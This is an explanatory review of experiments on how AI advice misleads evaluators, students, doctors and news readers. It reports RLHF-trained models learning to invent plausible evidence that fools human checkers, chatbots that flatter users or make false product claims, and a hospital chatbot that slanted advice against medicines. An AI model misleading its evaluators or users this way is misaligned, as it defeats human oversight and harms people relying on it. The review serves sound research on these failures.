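Approval, the share of outputs that evaluators judged correct, rose in all three cases, while the share that were actually correct hardly changed. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, so it measures over-reliance among people whose job is to find mistakes. It rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and 18.3 on the programs, which the paper's abstract writes as percentages. The relative increases were about 59% and 62%. Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only from items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that they compared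 the two versions on the same items.

Evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's outputs as on the untrained model's. They used the full three minutes on the questions, spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model invented more plausible evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. Its programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, but its clearer layout let the evaluator find the error.

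Evaluators also expressed high confidence in more of the wrong outputs, but the payment scheme makes this hard to interpret. For programs, a judgment made with 100% confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, while "unsure" earned $2. Someone who thought a program equally likely to be right or wrong could expect $5 from claiming certainty. The scheme was designed to discourage "unsure", so the experiment provides little evidence about calibration or about how often evaluators would otherwise have suspended judgment.

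Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of an imitation of human ratings. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the increase in false positives.

### Three measures of the same evaluators

Approval can rise even when correctness doesn't. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 of them right, and training makes either the wrong answers or all the answers more convincing without changing how many are right.

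| | Before training | Wrong answers more convincing | All answers more convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, approved | 35 | 35 | 47 |
| Right, rejected | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Wrong, approved | 20 | 32 | 32 |
| Wrong, rejected | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| **Approval** | 55% | 67% | 79% |
| **Evaluator accuracy** | 65% | 53% | 65% |
| **False positive rate** | 40% | 64% | 64% |

A developer who tracked approval would choose the model in the last column, although it is correct no more often than the others. Evaluator accuracy would show no harm from that model, because evaluators approve 12 more wrong answers but also 12 more right ones. The false positive rate rises for both trained models, but it can't show whether evaluators have become worse at telling right from wrong or just more willing to approve. Their sensitivity, calculated with the signal detection formula, falls from 0.8 to 0.2 in the middle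 column and rises to 1.2 in the last.

The published results allow a rough check of which pattern occurred in the experiment. Evaluators make two kinds of error, approving wrong outputs and rejecting right ones. Adding the two gives the error rate, and subtracting the second from the first gives approval minus correctness. Therefore, as shares of all outputs:

change in wrong outputs approved = ½ × (change in error rate + change in approval − change in correctness)

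change in right outputs rejected = ½ × (change in error rate − change in approval + change in correctness)

For the questions with the general reward, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness changed by −1.8 points. This implies that approvals of wrong answers rose by 9.3 points, while rejections of right answers fell by only 1.9. For the programs, if correctness stayed level, approvals of wrong programs rose by about 14 points and rejections of right programs barely changed. Both results are close to the middle column, so the evaluators had become worse at telling right from wrong. With the specific reward, their error rate was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

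### Whether the training was realistic

The strength of the paper's claim depends on whether its training resembled ordinary practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it did not. The training software had cut the stories to about 480 tokens, and in 86–88% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given the question, the answers and the argument but never the story, so they had no way to recognize a correct answer. The model therefore had almost no way to improve except by learning to sound convincing.

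Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward but gave both models the full story. They also switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can process longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but again cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy barely improved, which suggests that access to the story accounted for most of the gain.

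The human evaluation was not repeated after training, so nobody knows whether the remaining errors were harder to spot. Suppose the false positive rate had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2%. Of every 100 answers, evaluators would have approved about 24 wrong ones before training and about 20 after it, because there would have been far fewer wrong answers to approve. The model would be safer overall, even though evaluators would be more likely to approve each error.

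Wen and colleagues replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that truncation is common in popular training software and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read a long article. The second argument is partly right, since hurried raters do judge by plausibility. But the evaluators in the experiment could consult the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. A rater's lack of time also doesn't explain why the model itself should see only part of the story.

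The programming result is better supported. Truncation affected about 30% of the problem descriptions, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The experiment is good evidence that training with a reward that can't detect errors can produce errors that people can't detect either, but poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does this.

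*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for chatbots trained in a simulated shop. Missing information can't explain this result, because the chatbots could always see a table of product features. Another language model played the customer, who could not see the table, and rated the service. The paper also scored whether the customer got what they needed: −1 for a product that failed the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable one. As training went on, satisfaction rose and this score fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did.

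As a safeguard, simulated customers gave their ratings only after seeing how the purchase had turned out. Satisfaction and real benefit to the customer then rose together, and both also improved in a test with human users. Delaying the rating made approval a better proxy for real benefit, because customers no longer had to guess whether the advice was good.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that more than 80% of responses earned the top satisfaction rating after RLHF. In a shopping test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true but misleading statements than before the training.

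### More time and help from AI

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received research guidelines written by GPT-4.

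The guidelines didn't help. Participants scored 73% with them and 74% without. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so people who accepted every answer without research would have done about as well. Ten people who researched the questions with no AI help scored 73%. The AI's answers seem to have made no difference to accuracy, but after their research, participants had become more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues think that people took support for any part of an answer as support for its conclusion.

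In their other experiment, 192 people each answered four questions and could ask a chatbot about them. The chatbot was wrong about one of the four. Half the people first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. They did better on the questions that the chatbot got wrong, but not detectably better overall, and their Brier scores were worse. The arguments made them less confident in the chatbot, which was usually right. This safeguard would look helpful on a measure of over-reliance, neutral on accuracy, and harmful on calibration.

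*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested opposing arguments with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one pair of claims about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development. In one experiment, two copies of the model argued for opposite claims, and accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In another, a single copy argued for one claim, which was false half the time, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

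People who read a debate gained 19 points more in accuracy than people who heard one side, but their final accuracy was only 9 points higher because they had started lower. Part of their gain may reflect an unusually low starting score. Debate helped AI judges less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% in one test, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop may be due to chance.

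Evaluators can also get help from AI-written critiques of the work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that such critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that the critic can also invent problems, which could lead people to reject good work.

The experiments by Recchia and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues test whether people can catch a model's errors. They don't compare the same model before and after training for approval, so they can't settle whether RLHF makes newer models harder to check.

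### Novices with a flattering chatbot

Developers have also trained chatbots on ratings from ordinary users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model agreed with users too readily, and the company blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) tested how such agreement affects novices.

In one experiment, 24 undergraduates tried to repair two faulty machine learning programs, each with four planted errors. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program, and used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other. Both chatbots received a list of the student's likely misconceptions, which another model had inferred from the conversation. The researchers instructed the highly sycophantic chatbot to support the student's ideas. The less sycophantic one had no such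 instruction and tended to correct mistakes. Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in their program's performance with the less sycophantic chatbot, compared with 5% with the highly sycophantic one.

To find out why, two researchers reviewed each student's questions, the chatbot's replies and the changes to the code. They labeled each event, for example as a question containing a misconception, a reply confirming it or a change that made the program worse. They then grouped the events into stretches of work with a single goal and put each stretch into one of five classes:

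| Class | What happened |
|---|---|
| Over-reliance | The chatbot confirmed a mistaken idea and the student acted on it |
| Appropriate reliance on the chatbot | The student acted on helpful advice |
| Under-reliance | The student ignored helpful advice |
| Appropriate self-reliance | The chatbot confirmed a mistaken idea and the student ignored it |
| Conceptual | The student asked for an explanation and changed no code |

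The coders checked their agreement on six of the 48 sessions. It was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Overall reliance, which combines the first two classes, did not differ detectably between the chatbots (z = 0.22). A z-score is the difference divided by its standard error, and researchers usually look for about 2 or more. Over-reliance did differ (z = 3.53), taking up 47% of the students' working time with the flattering chatbot and 3% with the corrective one. The flattering chatbot led students to make wrong changes, while the corrective one led them to make right ones. A study that measured only overall reliance would have found no harm, because students followed both chatbots about equally.

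The finding of equal reliance is less secure than the finding on over-reliance. The z-score of 3.53 matches a test with 24 observations for each chatbot. If the test of overall reliance had the same number of observations, it could have missed a difference of 20 points.

The usual formula for over-reliance might also have found no harm, because it divides the wrong advice accepted by the wrong advice given. Suppose students follow 80% of all suggestions, good or bad, and each chatbot makes 100 suggestions:

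| | Flattering chatbot | Corrective chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Bad suggestions made | 60 | 5 |
| All suggestions followed | 80 | 80 |
| Bad suggestions followed | 48 | 4 |
| Bad suggestions followed ÷ bad suggestions made | 80% | 80% |

The students in this example are equally credulous with both chatbots, and the harm comes from the amount of bad advice they receive. Bo and colleagues could detect that kind of harm because they measured over-reliance as a share of all the work. But their measure can't show that flattery made students more credulous, because by their definition a student can over-rely only when the chatbot confirms a mistake.

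The two measures of belief also gave different results. Students rated 12 statements about the program before and after using each chatbot, on a scale from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The number of statements they rated on the correct side of zero did not differ detectably between the chatbots. When the researchers weighted the answers by confidence, students did worse with the flattering chatbot. The corrective chatbot had weakened their mistaken beliefs, which the flattering one left largely unchanged. A before-and-after test of the flattering chatbot alone would therefore have shown no significant change, as with the user who already believed in the supplement.

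Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 did not notice that one was more sycophantic. They did report that the corrective chatbot offered more alternative ideas and that their program improved more with it. Some sign of the harm therefore appeared in their ratings, but not in their ratings of the chatbots' overall quality.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of sycophancy in ordinary use. Bo and colleagues encouraged students to begin with their own theories, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more mistakes to confirm. The list of likely misconceptions also made the other chatbot correct students more than an ordinary one would, because the model that compiled the list had access to the solutions.

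## Wrong AI advice in medicine

In Bo and colleagues' experiment, bad advice lowered students' performance on a practice program. Bad medical advice can injure people, but only if someone accepts it, it changes a patient's treatment, and nobody catches the mistake in time. Most experiments measure only the diagnosis, which researchers can score against an answer key.

### A chatbot's accuracy and its users' accuracy

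The usual test of a medical chatbot gives it a complete written case. Bean and colleagues compared that test with conversations between chatbots and people in a randomized study, summarized in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026). The study involved 1,298 members of the public and three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). Given prepared descriptions, the models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When people had to describe the problem themselves, the figure was below 34.5%, and people with a chatbot did no better than a control group without AI.

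The models' error rate of about 5% was therefore a poor measure of harm. It made the chatbots look far more useful than they were, since people who used them still failed about two-thirds of the time. Their failure rate doesn't measure harm either, because people without AI failed about as often, which puts the treatment effect close to zero.

A model's error rate also depends on how much clinical information it gets and how strictly researchers score its answers. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) describes a test of GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, on 206 clinical images. The model's first diagnosis was right 8.3% of the time without clinical context and 29.1% with it. The right diagnosis appeared somewhere in its list 63.6% of the time. Newer models are more accurate but can still fail to request missing details. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models on deciding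 how urgently patients need care. The models often recommended non-urgent care when the patient had given too little information to judge the urgency.

Even an accurate error rate is only part of the calculation:

effect on users' accuracy = (share of AI answers that are right × gain from a right answer) − (share that are wrong × loss from a wrong answer)

The gain from correct AI advice and the loss from wrong advice depend on the user. Xu and colleagues estimated both in an experiment on skin disease with nearly 800 people. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, a language model's explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are in percentage points, the AI helps lay people on average as long as it is wrong less than 38%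 of the time (13 ÷ 34). At a 10% error rate, their accuracy would rise by almost 10 points on average, and reporting only that average would hide the 21-point loss. The health news site DHInsights reports that wrong answers without an explanation lowered accuracy by 14.6%, so the explanations made wrong advice more harmful.

Doctors don't necessarily benefit from an accurate model. In one trial that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes, GPT-4 did well on its own, but doctors who could use it did not diagnose detectably better than doctors with conventional resources. The trade magazine Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

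### Medical students and misleading explanations

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical training on 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group of 37 saw no explanations, a second saw correct AI-written explanations, and a third saw plausible explanations supporting a particular wrong answer, often based on accurate premises.

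Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, gives the accuracy of each group and the share of its errors that matched the answer the misleading explanation promoted. Multiplying the two shows how all the answers were distributed:

| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| The promoted wrong answer | 20% | 23% | 64% |
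| Another wrong answer | 59% | 54% | 27% |
| Average confidence, out of 3 | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Misleading explanations lowered accuracy by 12 points, but they raised the share of students choosing the wrong answer they promoted by 44 points. Most of that increase came from students who would otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer. Accuracy therefore understates how strongly the explanations influenced students. Switching from one wrong diagnosis to another can matter to a patient, since one may lead to a harmless treatment and the other to a dangerous one.

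Teng and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations did more harm than correct ones did good, because the correct ones produced no significant gain. This is puzzling. If each question had five options, random guessing would have scored 20%, so the students without explanations knew very little and had much room to improve. Students who couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones should have followed both about equally, yet 64% chose the answer that a misleading explanation supported and only 23% chose the answer that a correct one supported. Perhaps the misleading explanations pointed more clearly to one option.

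The result doesn't hold for medical students in general. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a language model diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than both students without one and the model alone. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, note that Teng and colleagues' students took an artificial test without supervision. They contrast this with a survey of 372 senior students who used AI under experienced clinicians. Those who used AI more tended to have higher AI literacy, which was in turn associated with better self-reported critical thinking.

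The confidence results show a harm that accuracy doesn't measure. Correct explanations raised confidence as much as misleading ones did, including on questions that students got wrong. With correct explanations, students were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but with misleading explanations they were about equally confident in both, so they couldn't use their confidence to judge when to ask for help. Teng and colleagues describe this as a failure of calibration, although a three-point scale can't show whether confidence matched the percentage of right answers.

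Doctors' confidence in a diagnosis can change even when the diagnosis stays the same. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then reconsidered them with AI advice. They changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings and their classification in 9.7%. The study had no control group that took a second look without AI, so some of the changes may have come from looking twice.

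### Doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half the doctors received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

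| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The main score also gave credit for good evidence and sensible next steps, so a doctor could get the first diagnosis wrong and still earn part of the score. The control group received flawless AI advice rather than none, so the trial can't show whether doctors would have done better without the tool.

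All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output. The training did not prevent the loss, but it may have reduced it. To find out, the researchers would have needed a group of untrained doctors.

Errors in half the cases are also far more frequent than a hospital would be likely to tolerate. If the whole 14-point loss came from the three flawed cases, the average loss on each of those was 28 points. For a tool that is wrong in one case out of 20, the average loss would then be:

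0.05 × 28 = 1.4 points

This assumes that doctors would catch the same share of errors when errors are rare. They might catch a smaller share, because a tool that is nearly always right gives them little reason to check.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) showed doctors an AI assistant's own answers, without planting errors in them. They built the assistant, CORA, which searches medical literature and cites its sources. For each of 16 questions, 46 dermatology doctors first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and judged whether each cited source supported it. They could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

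The doctors changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time. Both figures depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
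|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

Citations, which are meant as a safeguard, helped doctors accept good advice, but doctors usually gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The comparison doesn't prove that the citations caused this, because a doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Doctors in the experiment also had to examine every source, whereas in ordinary practice they might not open them.

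The counts also imply that CORA's answer was right in six of the 23 harmful changes. In those cases, doctors had agreed with it at first and then switched to a different answer. A measure of over-reliance would leave those six out because nobody accepted wrong advice.

Doctors did better in Xu and colleagues' experiment, where their accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it. The doctors became more deferential when they saw the AI's answer first. But making a diagnosis first protects doctors only partly. Chanda and colleagues' doctors also answered before seeing CORA's advice, and they still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when it was wrong. The gap between lay people and doctors in Xu and colleagues' experiment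 may not be due to expertise alone, because lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, while doctors listed possible skin diseases.

### How often, how serious and who catches it

Diagnostic accuracy counts every mistake equally. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors using CORA corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. CORA therefore helped on balance unless the average new mistake was more than 4.8 times as harmful as the average mistake corrected (110 ÷ 23). That could happen if the corrections mostly concerned mild rashes and the new mistakes included missed cancers. To rule this out, researchers would have to record how serious each mistake was.

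The models in *CARE-Bench* made mistakes in both directions. They often treated urgent cases as non-urgent, and they often sent people to a doctor who could have looked after themselves. Suppose two models each make ten mistakes in 100 cases, and a missed emergency does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary appointment:

| | Unnecessary appointments | Missed emergencies | Accuracy | Weighted harm |
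|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 1 | 90% | 59 |
| Model B | 1 | 9 | 90% | 451 |

The result depends on the invented weight of 50, but few doctors would defend weighting all errors equally, as accuracy does. Some researchers weight errors differently. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* scores the effect of AI advice by combining the accuracy of a doctor's insulin dose with the doctor's confidence. But that score still measures the doctor's decision, not the harm to the patient, and a slightly wrong dose may have no effect on one patient and put another in hospital.

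Mistakes can also get worse without becoming more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI help to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the percentage was above or below 25%. Under time pressure, the rate stayed at about 7% but the estimates were further from the truth, though there were too few cases for a firm statistical test. A hospital that tracked only how often the AI misled its pathologists would have missed this difference.

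A trial in which the AI made its own errors is more reassuring than trials with planted errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) covers 5,264 AI-assisted readings of lung tissue. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, or 2.3%. Readers changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477 readings and a right diagnosis to a wrong one in 32, of which 12 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. Unlike Qazi and colleagues' trial, which measures the effect of errors when they occur, the lung trial measures how much harm they do at the rate this particular tool makes them.

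Written cases can overstate injury because they end with the diagnosis. In a clinic, a test result may contradict it, a colleague may disagree, or the patient may come back. Written cases can also understate injury. A patient whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may never see a doctor, and a wrong diagnosis on a patient's record may influence every doctor who reads it later. For each type of mistake, the quantity of interest is:

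expected injury = number of mistakes × chance that nobody corrects them in time × average injury if nobody does

Experiments on written cases estimate the number of mistakes, not the injuries they cause. If doctors catch 95% of one kind of mistake and 20% of another, the second kind could cause more injuries even if it is a tenth as common.

### Prescriptions, tests and return visits

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, tracked patients through to their treatment. For a month in 2025, a public hospital in Sichuan, China, offered a chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked online with participating doctors. The analysis covers 11,666 visits. The chatbot asked about symptoms, interpreted patients' concerns and gave general medical information, with reminders that doctors should make the decisions. The paper does not describe any instruction to the chatbot to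 discourage medicines.

The chatbot was much more cautious about medicines than about diagnostic tests. When it mentioned tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 19.1% for general medicines, 7.8% for antibiotics and 3.8% for traditional Chinese medicine. It also usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned general medicines in 11.4% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned them in 58.9% of its replies. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training that developers use partly to limit their legal liability, since a company is more likely to be sued over a harmful drug than over an unnecessary test.

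This advice was slanted, but the study does not show that it was misleading. The study used GPT-4o to classify whether each reply recommended or cautioned against something, not whether the reply was accurate. A warning about the side effects of antibiotics can be true and useful. It would be misleading if it left patients thinking antibiotics were more dangerous than they are, but the study did not measure what patients believed.

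Chen and colleagues argue that the slant reflects design choices. Their evidence is that six other models, given the same patient messages, recommended medicines without caution at rates ranging from 10% to 56%. Some of that spread comes from the classification, which counted GPT-4o's frequent statements that a doctor "may prescribe" a drug as recommendations. But all six models recommended tests much more freely than medicines.

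| Outcome | Average | Effect of offering the chatbot | Effect three to six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit led to a prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | None detected |
| Visit included a diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +1.6 points (weak evidence) |
| Patient returned within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 points (weak evidence) | – |
| Total spending per visit | 206 yuan | None detected | – |

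Only 17% of patients who were offered the chatbot used it. If the offer had no effect on patients who didn't use it, using the chatbot lowered the chance of a prescription by about 27 percentage points and raised the chance of a test by 16. The offer changed visits more when the doctor had said that patients' outside medical knowledge was very helpful. Among these doctors, it reduced prescriptions by about 10 points and raised testing by 9, compared with changes of 3.5 points and less than 1 point among other doctors.

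The experiment randomized access to a chatbot, not the slant of its advice. Even a neutral chatbot might have changed patients' care by helping them organize their symptoms beforehand. The care changed in the same direction as the advice, which supports Chen and colleagues' explanation, but a group with a neutral chatbot would have tested it directly.

To measure the effect on later visits, the researchers grouped patients by whether their first visit in the experiment came with an offer. An offer raised testing by 3.6 points at the first visit and by 1.6 points at later visits, which suggests that about 44% of the effect persisted, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be zero. The effect on prescribing disappeared, and doctors did not change how they treated patients without the chatbot, during or after the experiment.

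These outcomes are closer to injury than a score on a written case, but they are harder to interpret because there are no correct answers to check them against. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, so a missing antibiotic prescription may have spared the patient side effects or left an infection untreated. The small drop in return visits may mean that patients recovered sooner, or only that they felt less need to come back. Patients with access to the chatbot were less likely to say they would fully follow their doctor's advice (84.5%, compared with about 90%), but hospital records showed no detectable difference in whether they bought their medicines or completed their tests. Independent doctors could assess whether the slant did harm by reviewing a random sample of visits from both groups and judging whether each patient received the treatment they needed.

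## False explanations of news headlines

Unlike the hospital visits in Chen and colleagues' study, news headlines have correct answers that researchers can establish in advance.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate 20 headlines each from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system gave its own verdict and participants could revise theirs. About half the AI's verdicts were deliberately wrong. For 289 participants, the verdict was only "true" or "false". The other 300 also read a short explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. For example, one false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation called this true and described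 a nationwide bus tour.

An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), reported 23,840 ratings from 1,192 people, but about half of those people rated trivia instead of headlines.

### Effects on true and false headlines

The table shows average headline ratings, calculated from the published regression results. The first row is an estimate derived from how much people's ratings changed after they read explanations.

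| | False headlines | True headlines | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's verdict | about 2.0 | about 3.3 | about 1.3 |
| Honest verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.94 |
| Honest verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.16 |
| Deceptive verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 | −0.28 |

Compared with an honest verdict, a deceptive one raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. When the verdicts came with explanations, the effects grew to 1.03 and 1.41. For verdicts without explanations, the paper's text gives the fall in belief in true headlines as 1.72, but that figure is the difference between the effects on true and false headlines.

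All these effects are measured against an honest AI control. Compared with people's own first ratings, deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 0.9. These effects are a third smaller than those measured against honest AI because they exclude the help that an honest AI would have given.

On trivia, however, adding an explanation to a deceptive verdict made almost no difference. The verdict alone raised belief in false statements by 1.19 points, and the explanation raised it by another 0.01.

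Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because people revised their ratings further after reading them. For false headlines, the average revision was 0.68 points after deceptive explanations and 0.39 after honest ones. For true headlines, it was 0.94 and 0.54. However, people already leaned the right way on average, so honest explanations had less room to move them. The weight of advice adjusts for this by dividing how far people moved by how far they started from the adviser's position. If "true" counts as 5 and "false" as 1, deceptive explanations were more persuasive by this measure only for true headlines, where people moved roughly 41% of the way towards deceptive explanations and 31% towards honest ones. For false headlines, the figures were 22% and 39%.

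Some of the deceptive explanations were also logically invalid, meaning that they could be true even if the verdict was false. The bus tour seems to be an example, since Planned Parenthood could have announced a tour without announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza". On false headlines, valid deceptive explanations raised belief by 0.92 points, while invalid ones raised it by 0.57, no more than a verdict with no explanation did. On true headlines, validity made no detectable difference, as deceptive explanations lowered belief by 1.22 points when valid and 1.26 when invalid.

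Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to spot invalid arguments. Their results give some reason to expect this to keep people from believing false headlines, but little reason to expect it to keep them from rejecting true ones. The evidence is also indirect. The researchers didn't train anyone, and each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so comparing valid and invalid explanations also meant comparing different headlines.

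### Moving a belief and changing sides

The paper's title says that deceptive explanations change beliefs "more often", but the analysis measured how far people moved, not how many changed their minds. Wu and colleagues measured both in their experiment with 304 people. In 21% of responses, people switched to the AI's side. In another 38%, they moved towards the AI without switching, by becoming surer of a view it shared or less sure of one it opposed. Counting only the switches would therefore have missed nearly two-thirds of the responses that moved towards the AI.

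Counting only how often people change sides also understates the influence of confident wording. The results for answers in a hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral, or confident ("undoubtedly") tone show this.

| Tone | Average shift towards the AI, out of 100 | Changes of side, compared with hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | – |
| Neutral | 15.6 | More |
| Confident | 13.2 | No detectable difference |

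Wu and colleagues tested the effect of wording and did not test misleading output. The AI was always right on factual questions, and the other questions were matters of opinion. If confident wording has the same effect when the AI is wrong, some of its harm will come from strengthening false beliefs that people already hold. Counting how often people change sides can't detect that harm.

The headline experiment used a rating scale with a midpoint of 3. Deceptive explanations raised the average rating of false headlines to 2.64, still on the "false" side, but lowered the average for true headlines across the midpoint, from about 3.3 to 2.36. These averages don't show how many individuals crossed the midpoint, but they suggest that counting only changed sides could underestimate how much deception raised the ratings of false headlines.

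### Why belief in false headlines is a poor score

Deceptive explanations made people too skeptical of true headlines, and this was the larger of the two effects that Danry and colleagues found. A study that used only false headlines would have missed it, and could lead to the wrong safeguard, such as encouraging skepticism in general. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary by the research team, says that it is essential to encourage people to be skeptical, but this could make them doubt true headlines even more.

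Suppose a warning led these readers to rate every headline half a point lower. Their average for false headlines would fall from 2.64 to 2.14, undoing most of the damage on that measure. But their average for true headlines would fall from 2.36 to 1.86, making those ratings even less accurate. Discernment, the average for true headlines minus the average for false ones, would stay at −0.28, so readers would still find false headlines slightly more believable than true ones.

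Guay and colleagues give two reasons to count belief in true items. First, rejecting a truth often means accepting a falsehood. For example, someone who disbelieves accurate reports that a vaccine works may conclude that it doesn't work. Second, people see far more true news than false news, so a general increase in distrust mostly affects true news. They add that some disinformation campaigns may aim to spread distrust instead of any particular false belief. A safeguard that made people doubt everything would help such a campaign.

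They also recommend reporting the two parts of discernment separately. A safeguard that lowers belief in false items by 6 points and in true items by 2 improves discernment by 4 points. A safeguard that raises belief in false items by 2 points and in true items by 6 improves it by the same amount. Someone worried about a dangerous rumor would want only the first safeguard.

Interventions against misinformation can cause general distrust. Hoes and colleagues randomly assigned 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong to see fact-checks, media literacy tips, news coverage of misinformation, or none of these. Participants then rated the accuracy of true and false claims. In the United States and Poland, almost all the interventions lowered belief in false claims, but they generally lowered belief in true ones too. The researchers had designed new versions of each intervention to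 avoid this side effect, but in almost all cases these did no better. In Hong Kong, none of the effects was statistically significant.

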